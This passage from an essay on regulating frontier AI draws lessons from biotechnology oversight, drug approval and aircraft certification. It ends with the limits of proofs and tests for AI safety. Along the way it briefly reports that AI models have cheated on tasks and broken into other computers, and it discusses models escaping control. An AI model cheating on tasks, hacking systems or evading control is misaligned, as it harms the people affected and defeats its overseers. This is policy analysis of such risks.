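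The Asilomar participants left out biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes and the release of modified organisms into the environment. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, replied to critics that these possibilities were still far off and that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on experiments scientists were already planning. This is a fair defence of the agenda, but it does not explain why only invited scientists should have decided. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private". Berg himself wrote that the participants had a stake in moving the science forward and in not leaving the rules to others.

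### The NIH guidelines

The day after the meeting, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. In June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned each of the others to one of four levels of physical containment. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes these levels.

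| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows inwards through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

The guidelines also specified how weak the bacteria had to be. Ordinary K-12 met the lowest standard, EK1. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to alter it to make it much less likely to survive outside the laboratory, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to submit data to NIH on how well it survived. A safer bacterium could make up for some of the uncertainty about the genes inside it.

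NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, and other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have covered companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The guidelines were voluntary for companies, and many submitted their plans to NIH. Control through grants worked because most American molecular biologists relied on public money. Frontier AI companies raise their money privately, so no research funder has similar control over them.

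The biochemist Erwin Chargaff was among those who warned against regulation by NIH, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH paid for much of the research and wanted it to succeed, a conflict of interest like that of the Atomic Energy Commission. NIH partly answered such criticism by opening up its advisory committee, which began with 14 members, all scientists. By the end of 1978 it had 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Anyone could propose a change to the guidelines, and the committee discussed it at an open meeting after a public comment period.

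NIH relaxed the rules as evidence arrived. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears. Working in a P4 laboratory, they put DNA from a mouse virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted others, and it kept revising the guidelines about every three months.

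In 2004, Berg wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of gene-splicing experiments without a documented hazard to public health. If 100 million experiments cause no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3 in 100 million, provided the experiments are representative and someone would have noticed any harm. But scientists did the early experiments under containment and did not do the ones NIH banned. The record is therefore good evidence that ordinary gene splicing is safe, but much weaker evidence about the banned experiments.

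*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of the guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. Scientists raised the alarm and wrote the first rules, although this hindered some of their own work. But the arrangement that lasted was backed by a government agency that could withhold money, and it included members from outside science.

### The Cambridge review board

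Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made its own decision rather than leaving it to NIH. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and the city council held crowded public hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments and decided to set up a review board, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Extensions kept the halt in place until February 1977.

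The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board. Sullivan (1976) told the council that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a view.

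He instead chose residents with different backgrounds, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a scholar of urban policy and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who owned a heating-oil business and later chaired the board. One member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, but no member had done research in biology.

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 experiments might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. Cambridge Day reports that the members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. They took 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

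The board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. On 7 February 1977 the council turned its recommendations into law by nine votes to none. Even Vellucci voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use bacteria that met at least the EK2 standard. The universities had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to find out whether any survived in laboratory workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses. More hazardous experiments remained illegal in the city. A new city committee would review every proposal. If NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, the committee had to approve the change. The health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules.

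As far as anyone can tell, the board was right that the research was safe. But one correct verdict is weak evidence of good judgement, since a board that approved everything would have reached the same one. The conditions it set are better evidence, because they show that the members had learned enough to ask what would happen if a modified germ resisted treatment or survived inside a worker. They required the universities to check for both.

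However, the board had expert help. NIH's committee had spent more than a year working out the containment levels, and the board kept them as its starting point. Cambridge Day also reports that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, and a lay panel may mistake good presentation for evidence. The case supports the view that non-experts can judge whether precautions are good enough when they have months to work, access to documents and rival experts to question. But much of the difficulty with advanced AI is that experts cannot estimate the danger, and the case gives less reason to think that a lay panel could.

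The board's members lived near the laboratories and would have shared the danger, so their neighbours had more reason to accept the board's verdict than one from Harvard. But an epidemic would have spread beyond the city, and people in the next town had no say.

The rules did not drive the industry away. In 1980 the Swiss-based Biogen announced plans to make recombinant DNA products in Cambridge, and the council recalled the board to consider manufacturing. Biogen opened its laboratory in 1982. *From Controversy to Cure* credits the city's early, clear rules for this. The nearby universities must have mattered too, since one of Biogen's founders was a scientist at MIT.

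### Modified crops in the United States and Europe

The Asilomar scientists had not addressed the release of modified organisms, which became the most bitter dispute about the technology. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing laws were enough and that agencies should judge each product rather than the method that produced it. The Food and Drug Administration regulated food, the Department of Agriculture regulated possible plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides. Developers often needed permits for field trials, but the food-safety review of a new crop was largely voluntary.

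The European Union treated genetic modification itself as a reason to scrutinize an organism. From 1990, anyone who wanted to release a modified organism needed consent first, and a 2001 law made the precautionary principle an explicit basis for the decision. Scientists assess each application, and then representatives of the member states vote. Often neither side has won a sufficient majority, leaving the final decision to the European Commission.

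American farmers adopted genetically modified crops quickly, and modified varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soybean and cotton fields. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food, but it identified a major problem with weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkillers. Controls also failed at times. In 2000, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells.

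The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later found that the halt had caused undue delay. European farmers have grown almost no modified crops except one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain, although the EU imports large amounts of modified animal feed. The European rules kept out crops that, judged on safety alone, were probably harmless.

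Many opponents had objections other than safety, such as the power of seed companies over farmers. *CRISPR Democracy* argues that citizens were reopening questions that the scientists at Asilomar had excluded. If so, better safety tests would not have settled the dispute in Europe or determined whose interests governments should put first. Governments kept refusing crops that their own scientific advisers considered safe.

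### Research that makes germs more dangerous

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work would show which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would use the results to make a weapon. The public argument began only after the teams had made the viruses and prepared the papers. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods but changed its mind after the scientists revised the papers, and the journals published both in 2012. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for a year.

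Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later made exceptions for ten. In December 2017, a review process replaced the pause. A funding agency had to identify proposals likely to create a more dangerous pandemic germ and send them to a panel in the health department, which weighed the risks against the benefits.

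By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Outsiders could not tell whether few scientists had proposed such work or the agencies had referred too little of it, partly because the department kept the panel's membership secret. A broader policy followed in 2024, but the magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that agencies such as NIH would still decide which experiments deserved tougher scrutiny.

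In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 directed officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than 14 months. Two days after the order, NIH announced that it would no longer accept applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

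*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of germs. Officials can apply a list easily, but it misses unlisted dangers. The new test can cover these, though it depends much more on judgement.

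Scientists first judge whether their proposal meets or might meet the definition, and state this in writing. If so, their institution must assess the risks and plan how to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous. A single federal review body then examines the proposal. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern, so it does not rely entirely on the proposals others send it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

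The funding agencies set up the review body, which officials describe as independent. It only makes a recommendation, and the agency that wants to fund the research decides. An expert in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table". As of early December 2026, the 2025 suspension is still in force. It will remain so until agencies have issued their detailed guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review process is in place.

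The policy does not bind laboratories that take no federal money. The 1976 NIH guidelines had the same gap. According to the policy, Congress would have to act to stop all such research. The policy leaves purely computational work mostly unrestricted, while a White House group monitors how AI and biology develop together.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 experts thought doing so would take at least another decade.

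That December, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not attack it either. If it found enough nutrients it could use, it might spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence showed that it would not pose such dangers, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make it. ZME Science reported that Adamala had been working towards mirror cells herself and stopped.

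Most of the decisions since then have been recommendations. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar produced a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, with possible regulation of the key technologies later. The US policy of July 2026 went further by counting the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it, though a private laboratory could still go ahead.

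The warning is a prediction. *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out that nobody has studied a mirror cell directly, although experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger certain immune responses. Researchers can test more steps of the argument in the same way, using molecules that cannot reproduce.

AI developers, by contrast, have already built models that cheat on tasks and break into other computers, so they have observed some of the dangerous behaviour instead of having to predict it. But they have no theory of AI behaviour as reliable as biologists' knowledge of how molecules fit together. This makes it harder to infer what a more capable model would do, or to design a harmless experiment that would settle the question.

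Mirror life is also easier to forbid than advanced AI. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without living cells, so a ban on mirror bacteria would give up little. The possible benefits of advanced AI are much larger, so a risk that justifies banning mirror bacteria would not always justify banning AI. A cell that can reproduce is also clearly different from a molecule that cannot, but nobody knows at what point an AI model becomes able to escape control.

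Adamala's warning is more credible because she gave up her own research. The heads of leading AI companies have also warned of catastrophe, but it is harder to judge how seriously they take the danger because they have kept building. Sincere experts can be mistaken, however. Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments in 1974, and the disasters they feared never came. Their caution delayed research by some months and required some expensive laboratories, and the NIH could loosen the rules once it knew more. A needless ban on mirror bacteria would probably do even less harm, but a needless halt to AI development could delay treatments for millions of patients.

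## Approval by required testing: medicines and aircraft

People who want governments to license frontier AI most often point to medicines and aircraft as precedents. In both industries, a company must run legally required tests, and a regulator must accept the results, before the company can sell a new product.

### How a medicine gets approved

In 1937 an American company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid medicine, then shipped it around the country without testing whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI, recounts how the disaster led to a 1938 law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The sedative thalidomide later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children,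 mostly outside the United States, and in 1962 Congress also made companies prove that their drugs work.

A company now starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then applies to the FDA to test the drug in people, and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase I trials test for toxic effects in a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase II trials give the drug to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III trials, often with thousands of patients, compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits all the data, and FDA staff review it and decide whether to approve the drug.

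The legal standard for a drug's effectiveness is "substantial evidence", which U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Trials need a control group because many patients recover without treatment. The burden of proof is on the company, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) allows approval to be refused either because results show that a drug is unsafe or because there is too little information to tell whether it is safe.

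Much of this evidence would not exist without the law. According to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion (FindLaw), the 1962 standard also applied to drugs already on sale, and the FDA had to withdraw approval from any that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. By 1984 the agency had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 older products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed them for years without a trial good enough to show whether they worked.

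The FDA can demand evidence most effectively while a company is still waiting for approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of follow-up research that companies had promised on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments. But some harms appear only after approval. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug's trials has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

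### Whether an FDA for AI could work

Approval regulation has two parts, required testing and the power to refuse. Carpenter and Ezell draw on formal models of approval to argue that these parts strengthen each other, since a regulator can dictate how companies test if they cannot sell anything without acceptable results. They also argue that the system depends on conditions that medicines largely meet and frontier AI does not yet meet.

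| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product | A molecule that stays the same | A model that developers and customers can modify |
| Identifiable companies | Known firms with staff who deal with the regulator | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
| Measurable harms | Known side effects with established tests | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
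| Visible testing | Registered trials involving hospitals and outside doctors | Tests mostly inside the company |
| Visible development | Doctors, insurers and police make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Large training runs use detectable amounts of computing power, but companies may not report them |

An AI model is not a clearly defined product, which makes it hard to decide what needs approval. Further training can change how a model behaves, and so can connecting it to new tools. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they took the same substance, but an incident involving one version of a model may reveal little about another. A regulator could define which changes require a new review, but it might overlook an important one.

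Measuring the harm is a harder problem. Doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how it usually progresses. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst outcomes from AI, and some may be outcomes nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

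Drug regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. They may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Tests of an AI model's hacking skill similarly stand in for the harm it might do. Doctors can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but there is no comparable way to check which AI test results predict a permanent loss of control.

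AI can also become dangerous before the point at which the FDA would approve a product. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would want to steal it. An unreleased AI model could be copied and used by a thief, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs, some later modifications and the data centres themselves should need approval. The Hugging Face breach has since shown that an unreleased model can cause harm without being stolen.

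Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop, and governments could begin with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learn from them. European drug regulators gradually moved towards the stricter American standard, which shows that countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that learning from experience could fail if the worst harm came first and left no way to recover.

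*Certified Safe* proposes to deal with early danger by requiring approval before training as well as before release. Like a later proposal by Anthropic, it is based on aircraft certification. To get permission to train, a developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would have to describe the model, forecast how its abilities would develop, and show that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could release it and which safeguards had to continue afterwards.

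This would put a check where the danger begins, but it would not supply the missing measurements. *Certified Safe* itself lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main difficulties. A regulator could still check security, or stop a training run if the model's abilities grew much faster than the developer had forecast. Official approval could make weak tests look stronger than they are. But removing the regulator would not improve the tests, and the developer, who stands to gain from going ahead, would then decide on the same poor evidence.

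### How an aircraft gets approved

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues three main certificates. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a factory to build it, and an airworthiness certificate allows an individual aircraft to fly (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). A company that modifies an existing design can often seek an amended type certificate instead of a new one.

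The familiar limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each way an aircraft's systems might fail, not to all of them together. It comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those resulted from system failures. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse and assumed that an aircraft might have 100 potentially catastrophic failures. The limit for each was therefore

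(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

No company can fly a new aircraft for billions of hours to check that it meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. If one sensor's failure alone could cause a crash, the risk is 1 in 100,000 per hour, or 10,000 times the limit. The calculation becomes unreliable if a fault can stay hidden, so the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires applicants to limit the chance of catastrophe from two combined failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight.

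The strictest limit applies only if engineers classify a failure as catastrophic. For a "major" failure, which pilots should be able to handle, the usual limit is one per 100,000 flight hours.

An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA is responsible for confirming that it does. But the FAA has long delegated much of this checking to selected employees of the manufacturers, who know the designs best. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

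### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed another 157.

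A single sensor would not have met the limit for a catastrophic failure, but Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major", assuming that pilots would react quickly and correctly. Boeing already had evidence against that assumption, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

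In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system because presenting it as new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the delegated employees agreed. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

The FAA had also delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. About 45 FAA employees oversaw the 1,500 Boeing employees who did the delegated work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents from this group said they had perceived "undue pressure".

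The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but other investigators also found serious weaknesses. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The inspector general also found that the process did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough. The problems went beyond the rules. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the software.

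Delegation does not always produce unsafe aircraft. Only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were already doing much of the checking. Other failures also contributed to the Lion Air crash. The previous crew had regained control by switching off power to the part that MCAS was moving, but the captain did not record this for the next crew. Even so, Congress had good reason to worry about delegated evaluation. Delegation works best for familiar parts with known failure rates, such as an ordinary valve, whereas MCAS was new software whose danger depended on how people would react. Most questions about a frontier model are more like the questions about MCAS than those about a valve.

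Congress passed a reform in December 2020. Manufacturers still choose the employees who do delegated work, but the U.S. Code requires the FAA to approve each one selected since January 2022. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reports that the FAA must also appoint its own safety advisers to work with them. Elias adds that putting undue pressure on these employees is now illegal, and that Congress repealed parts of a 2018 law telling the FAA to make full use of delegation. The inspector general still lists as open a recommendation to update the rule for modified aircraft, which Boeing used to certify the MAX.

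The FAA had separately taken back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing them for all of these aircraft, according to Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026). *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the decision followed an eight-month safety review. New designs need a different approval, which the FAA gave to a larger 737 MAX model in October after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

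### Who tests, when danger begins and whether permission can end

Companies pay for most of the testing in both industries, so company funding alone does not make a test worthless. Who judges the results matters more. Outside doctors treat the patients in most drug trials, often without knowing who has received the drug, and FDA employees decide what the data prove. Boeing employees judged much of Boeing's evidence, and frontier AI developers still judge most of theirs. A regulator could let developers keep running the tests but approve the plans in advance, require every relevant result and use its own staff to interpret them. It would need enough staff; Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

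Drug trials and test flights are dangerous too, but the danger falls mainly on volunteers and test pilots who, unlike Hugging Face, have agreed to take part. The FDA also reviews a drug's first human trial before it starts, well before the drug goes on sale. The equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to train a model or to test its dangerous abilities.

Regulators can withdraw permission for both medicines and aircraft, but this often happens only after people have died. The drug company Merck stopped selling the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued instructions to pilots but let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's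 lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

An AI regulator could avoid some of this delay by specifying in advance which results would suspend a model's approval. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers faster and more easily than a drug company can recall pills from millions of homes. But switching it off does not stop stolen copies, and after a loss of control people might be unable to switch it off at all. The regulator needs evidence about the risk of losing control before it approves a model, because withdrawing approval later may have no effect.

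## What theory and testing can show about control of an AI system

The two main kinds of evidence a developer can offer that people will keep control of a model are mathematical proof and test results. Proof would be more reliable, but nobody can yet prove much about how a large AI model will affect the world. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and in September 2026 they led OpenAI to hold back a model it had planned to release. Good test results are harder to interpret, because a model can pass for reasons that have little to do with safety.

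### Why no procedure can check every program

Some computer programs finish their work and stop, while others run forever. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extended Turing's result from stopping to doing harm. A journal published the paper in 2021. The proof assumes that a perfect checker exists and derives a contradiction:

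1. Suppose a checker can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input. Write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise does no harm.
4. Run the checker on the new program. Its verdict on harm also reveals whether T stops.
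5. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run and would take the state of the world as its input. Under these assumptions, nobody can write a procedure that blocks the system whenever it would do harm and lets it run whenever it would not.

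This rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that approves every harmless program and refuses all harmful ones. It is still possible to build a checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless. Such a checker would refuse some harmless programs, as usually happens when the developer bears the burden of proof.

People can also still prove things about particular programs, despite the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs for an imaginary computer that write as many symbols as they can before stopping. Among programs with five internal states, the record holder stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed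 the record. The question is still undecidable in general, for programs of all sizes.

The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, under which any property of what programs compute is undecidable if some programs have it and others do not. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes that this theorem applies in general to traits such as intelligence. The proof about harm does not depend on Rice's theorem.

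In practice, undecidability is a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of simulating the world an AI system would act in. Whether a program will do a specified thing within an hour is decidable, because someone can run it for an hour and see. But to find out safely whether an AI agent would harm people within an hour, someone would have to simulate the people, companies and computers it might affect. Nobody knows how to build a good enough simulation, though no theorem rules one out.

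Engineers already prove that some programs are correct, such as programs used in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this works only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence restricted in the same way could not help with epidemics or poverty. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because a developer could leave the AI unrestricted and check what it produces. For example, engineers could verify an AI's bridge design before anyone built it, even if nobody understood the method the AI used.

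"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" concedes that people use billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee and are right to feel safe enough. It doubts that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence, but says that computability theory cannot settle this. A regulator could conclude from the paper's theorem that it will never have a universal test for harm. It would still have to decide whether to demand systems designed to be checked or to accept evidence weaker than proof.

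### Mathematical safety guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for designing AI systems so that their safety can be checked. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They argue that developers of AI systems above some level of risk should have to provide strong quantitative guarantees of safety.

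The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or at least calculates a reliable upper limit on the chance that the system violates it. The table shows what each part would involve for a program that controls the temperature of a chemical plant and for a general-purpose AI agent.

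| Part | Temperature controller | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations for how the tank heats and cools | How people, companies and computers respond to anything the agent does |
| Safety specification | The tank stays below 200°C | The agent does not seriously harm anyone |
| Verifier | A proof covering every setting the controller can choose | A proof covering every action the agent can take |

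Such a proof would reduce the need to trust the developer. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a small regulator could check the developer's proof without repeating the developer's work. The AI could remain as hard to understand as today's models, provided the verifier could check its outputs.

A proof about an AI system's behavior is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the chance of the world model being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this minimum probability is about 90% for a task of 1,000 steps but only 37% for one of 10,000 steps. A proof covering an agent that works unsupervised for weeks would therefore need an extremely accurate world model.

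The most common objection, which the paper discusses at length, is that nobody can define harm in mathematical terms. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would need a great many facts about people's lives. The developer could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

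Dalrymple and colleagues suggest narrower substitutes for harm. In automated medical research, for example, the specification could limit how dangerous a newly designed molecule may be. This could work well in a single field. For harm in general, they suggest training a neural network to recognize it from examples. But the proof would then show only that the AI avoids what the network classifies as harm, and someone would still have to test the network.

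Critics also say that the world is too complicated to model. The paper replies that an AI able to take control would have to plan reliably in the real world, so an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This inference is weaker than the paper suggests, because an AI might carry such a model in its weights, where nobody could read or check it. The AI would also need to predict only the effects that mattered to its plan, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant effect of everything the AI might do. The paper's better reply is that every argument for safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

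AI is improving the verifier faster than the other parts. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page presented research on how language models make it feasible to prove much more software correct. This could soon help verify the ordinary programs around a model, such as those that isolate it from other computers. It does not help anyone write the definition of harm that a verifier would need to check a system against.

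The specification would also have to state how much risk is acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave that choice to collective deliberation.

### What a model can do

Without proofs, developers rely on tests. A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a certain kind of computer system. An alignment test measures how a model tends to act when it has a choice, for example whether it deceives the person it is working for.

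Capability tests have provided the simplest argument for safety, which is that a model lacks the ability to cause a disaster. Anthropic's original 2023 safety framework relied on this argument for its lower levels, classing a model as fairly safe if, for example, its advice on biological weapons was unreliable or no more useful than a search engine or textbook. Dalrymple and colleagues judged in 2024 that many language models were still at that stage.

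If a model passes a capability test, it has the ability, but it may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. Testers therefore have to try hard to make the model succeed before they conclude that it can't. A regulator should give more weight to a failure if the testers had plenty of time, skill and computing power.

The argument also becomes weaker as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI, this means the model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was safe because it was bad at hacking, so it needed evidence that its safeguards would work and that the model would behave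 well.

### A small safety case

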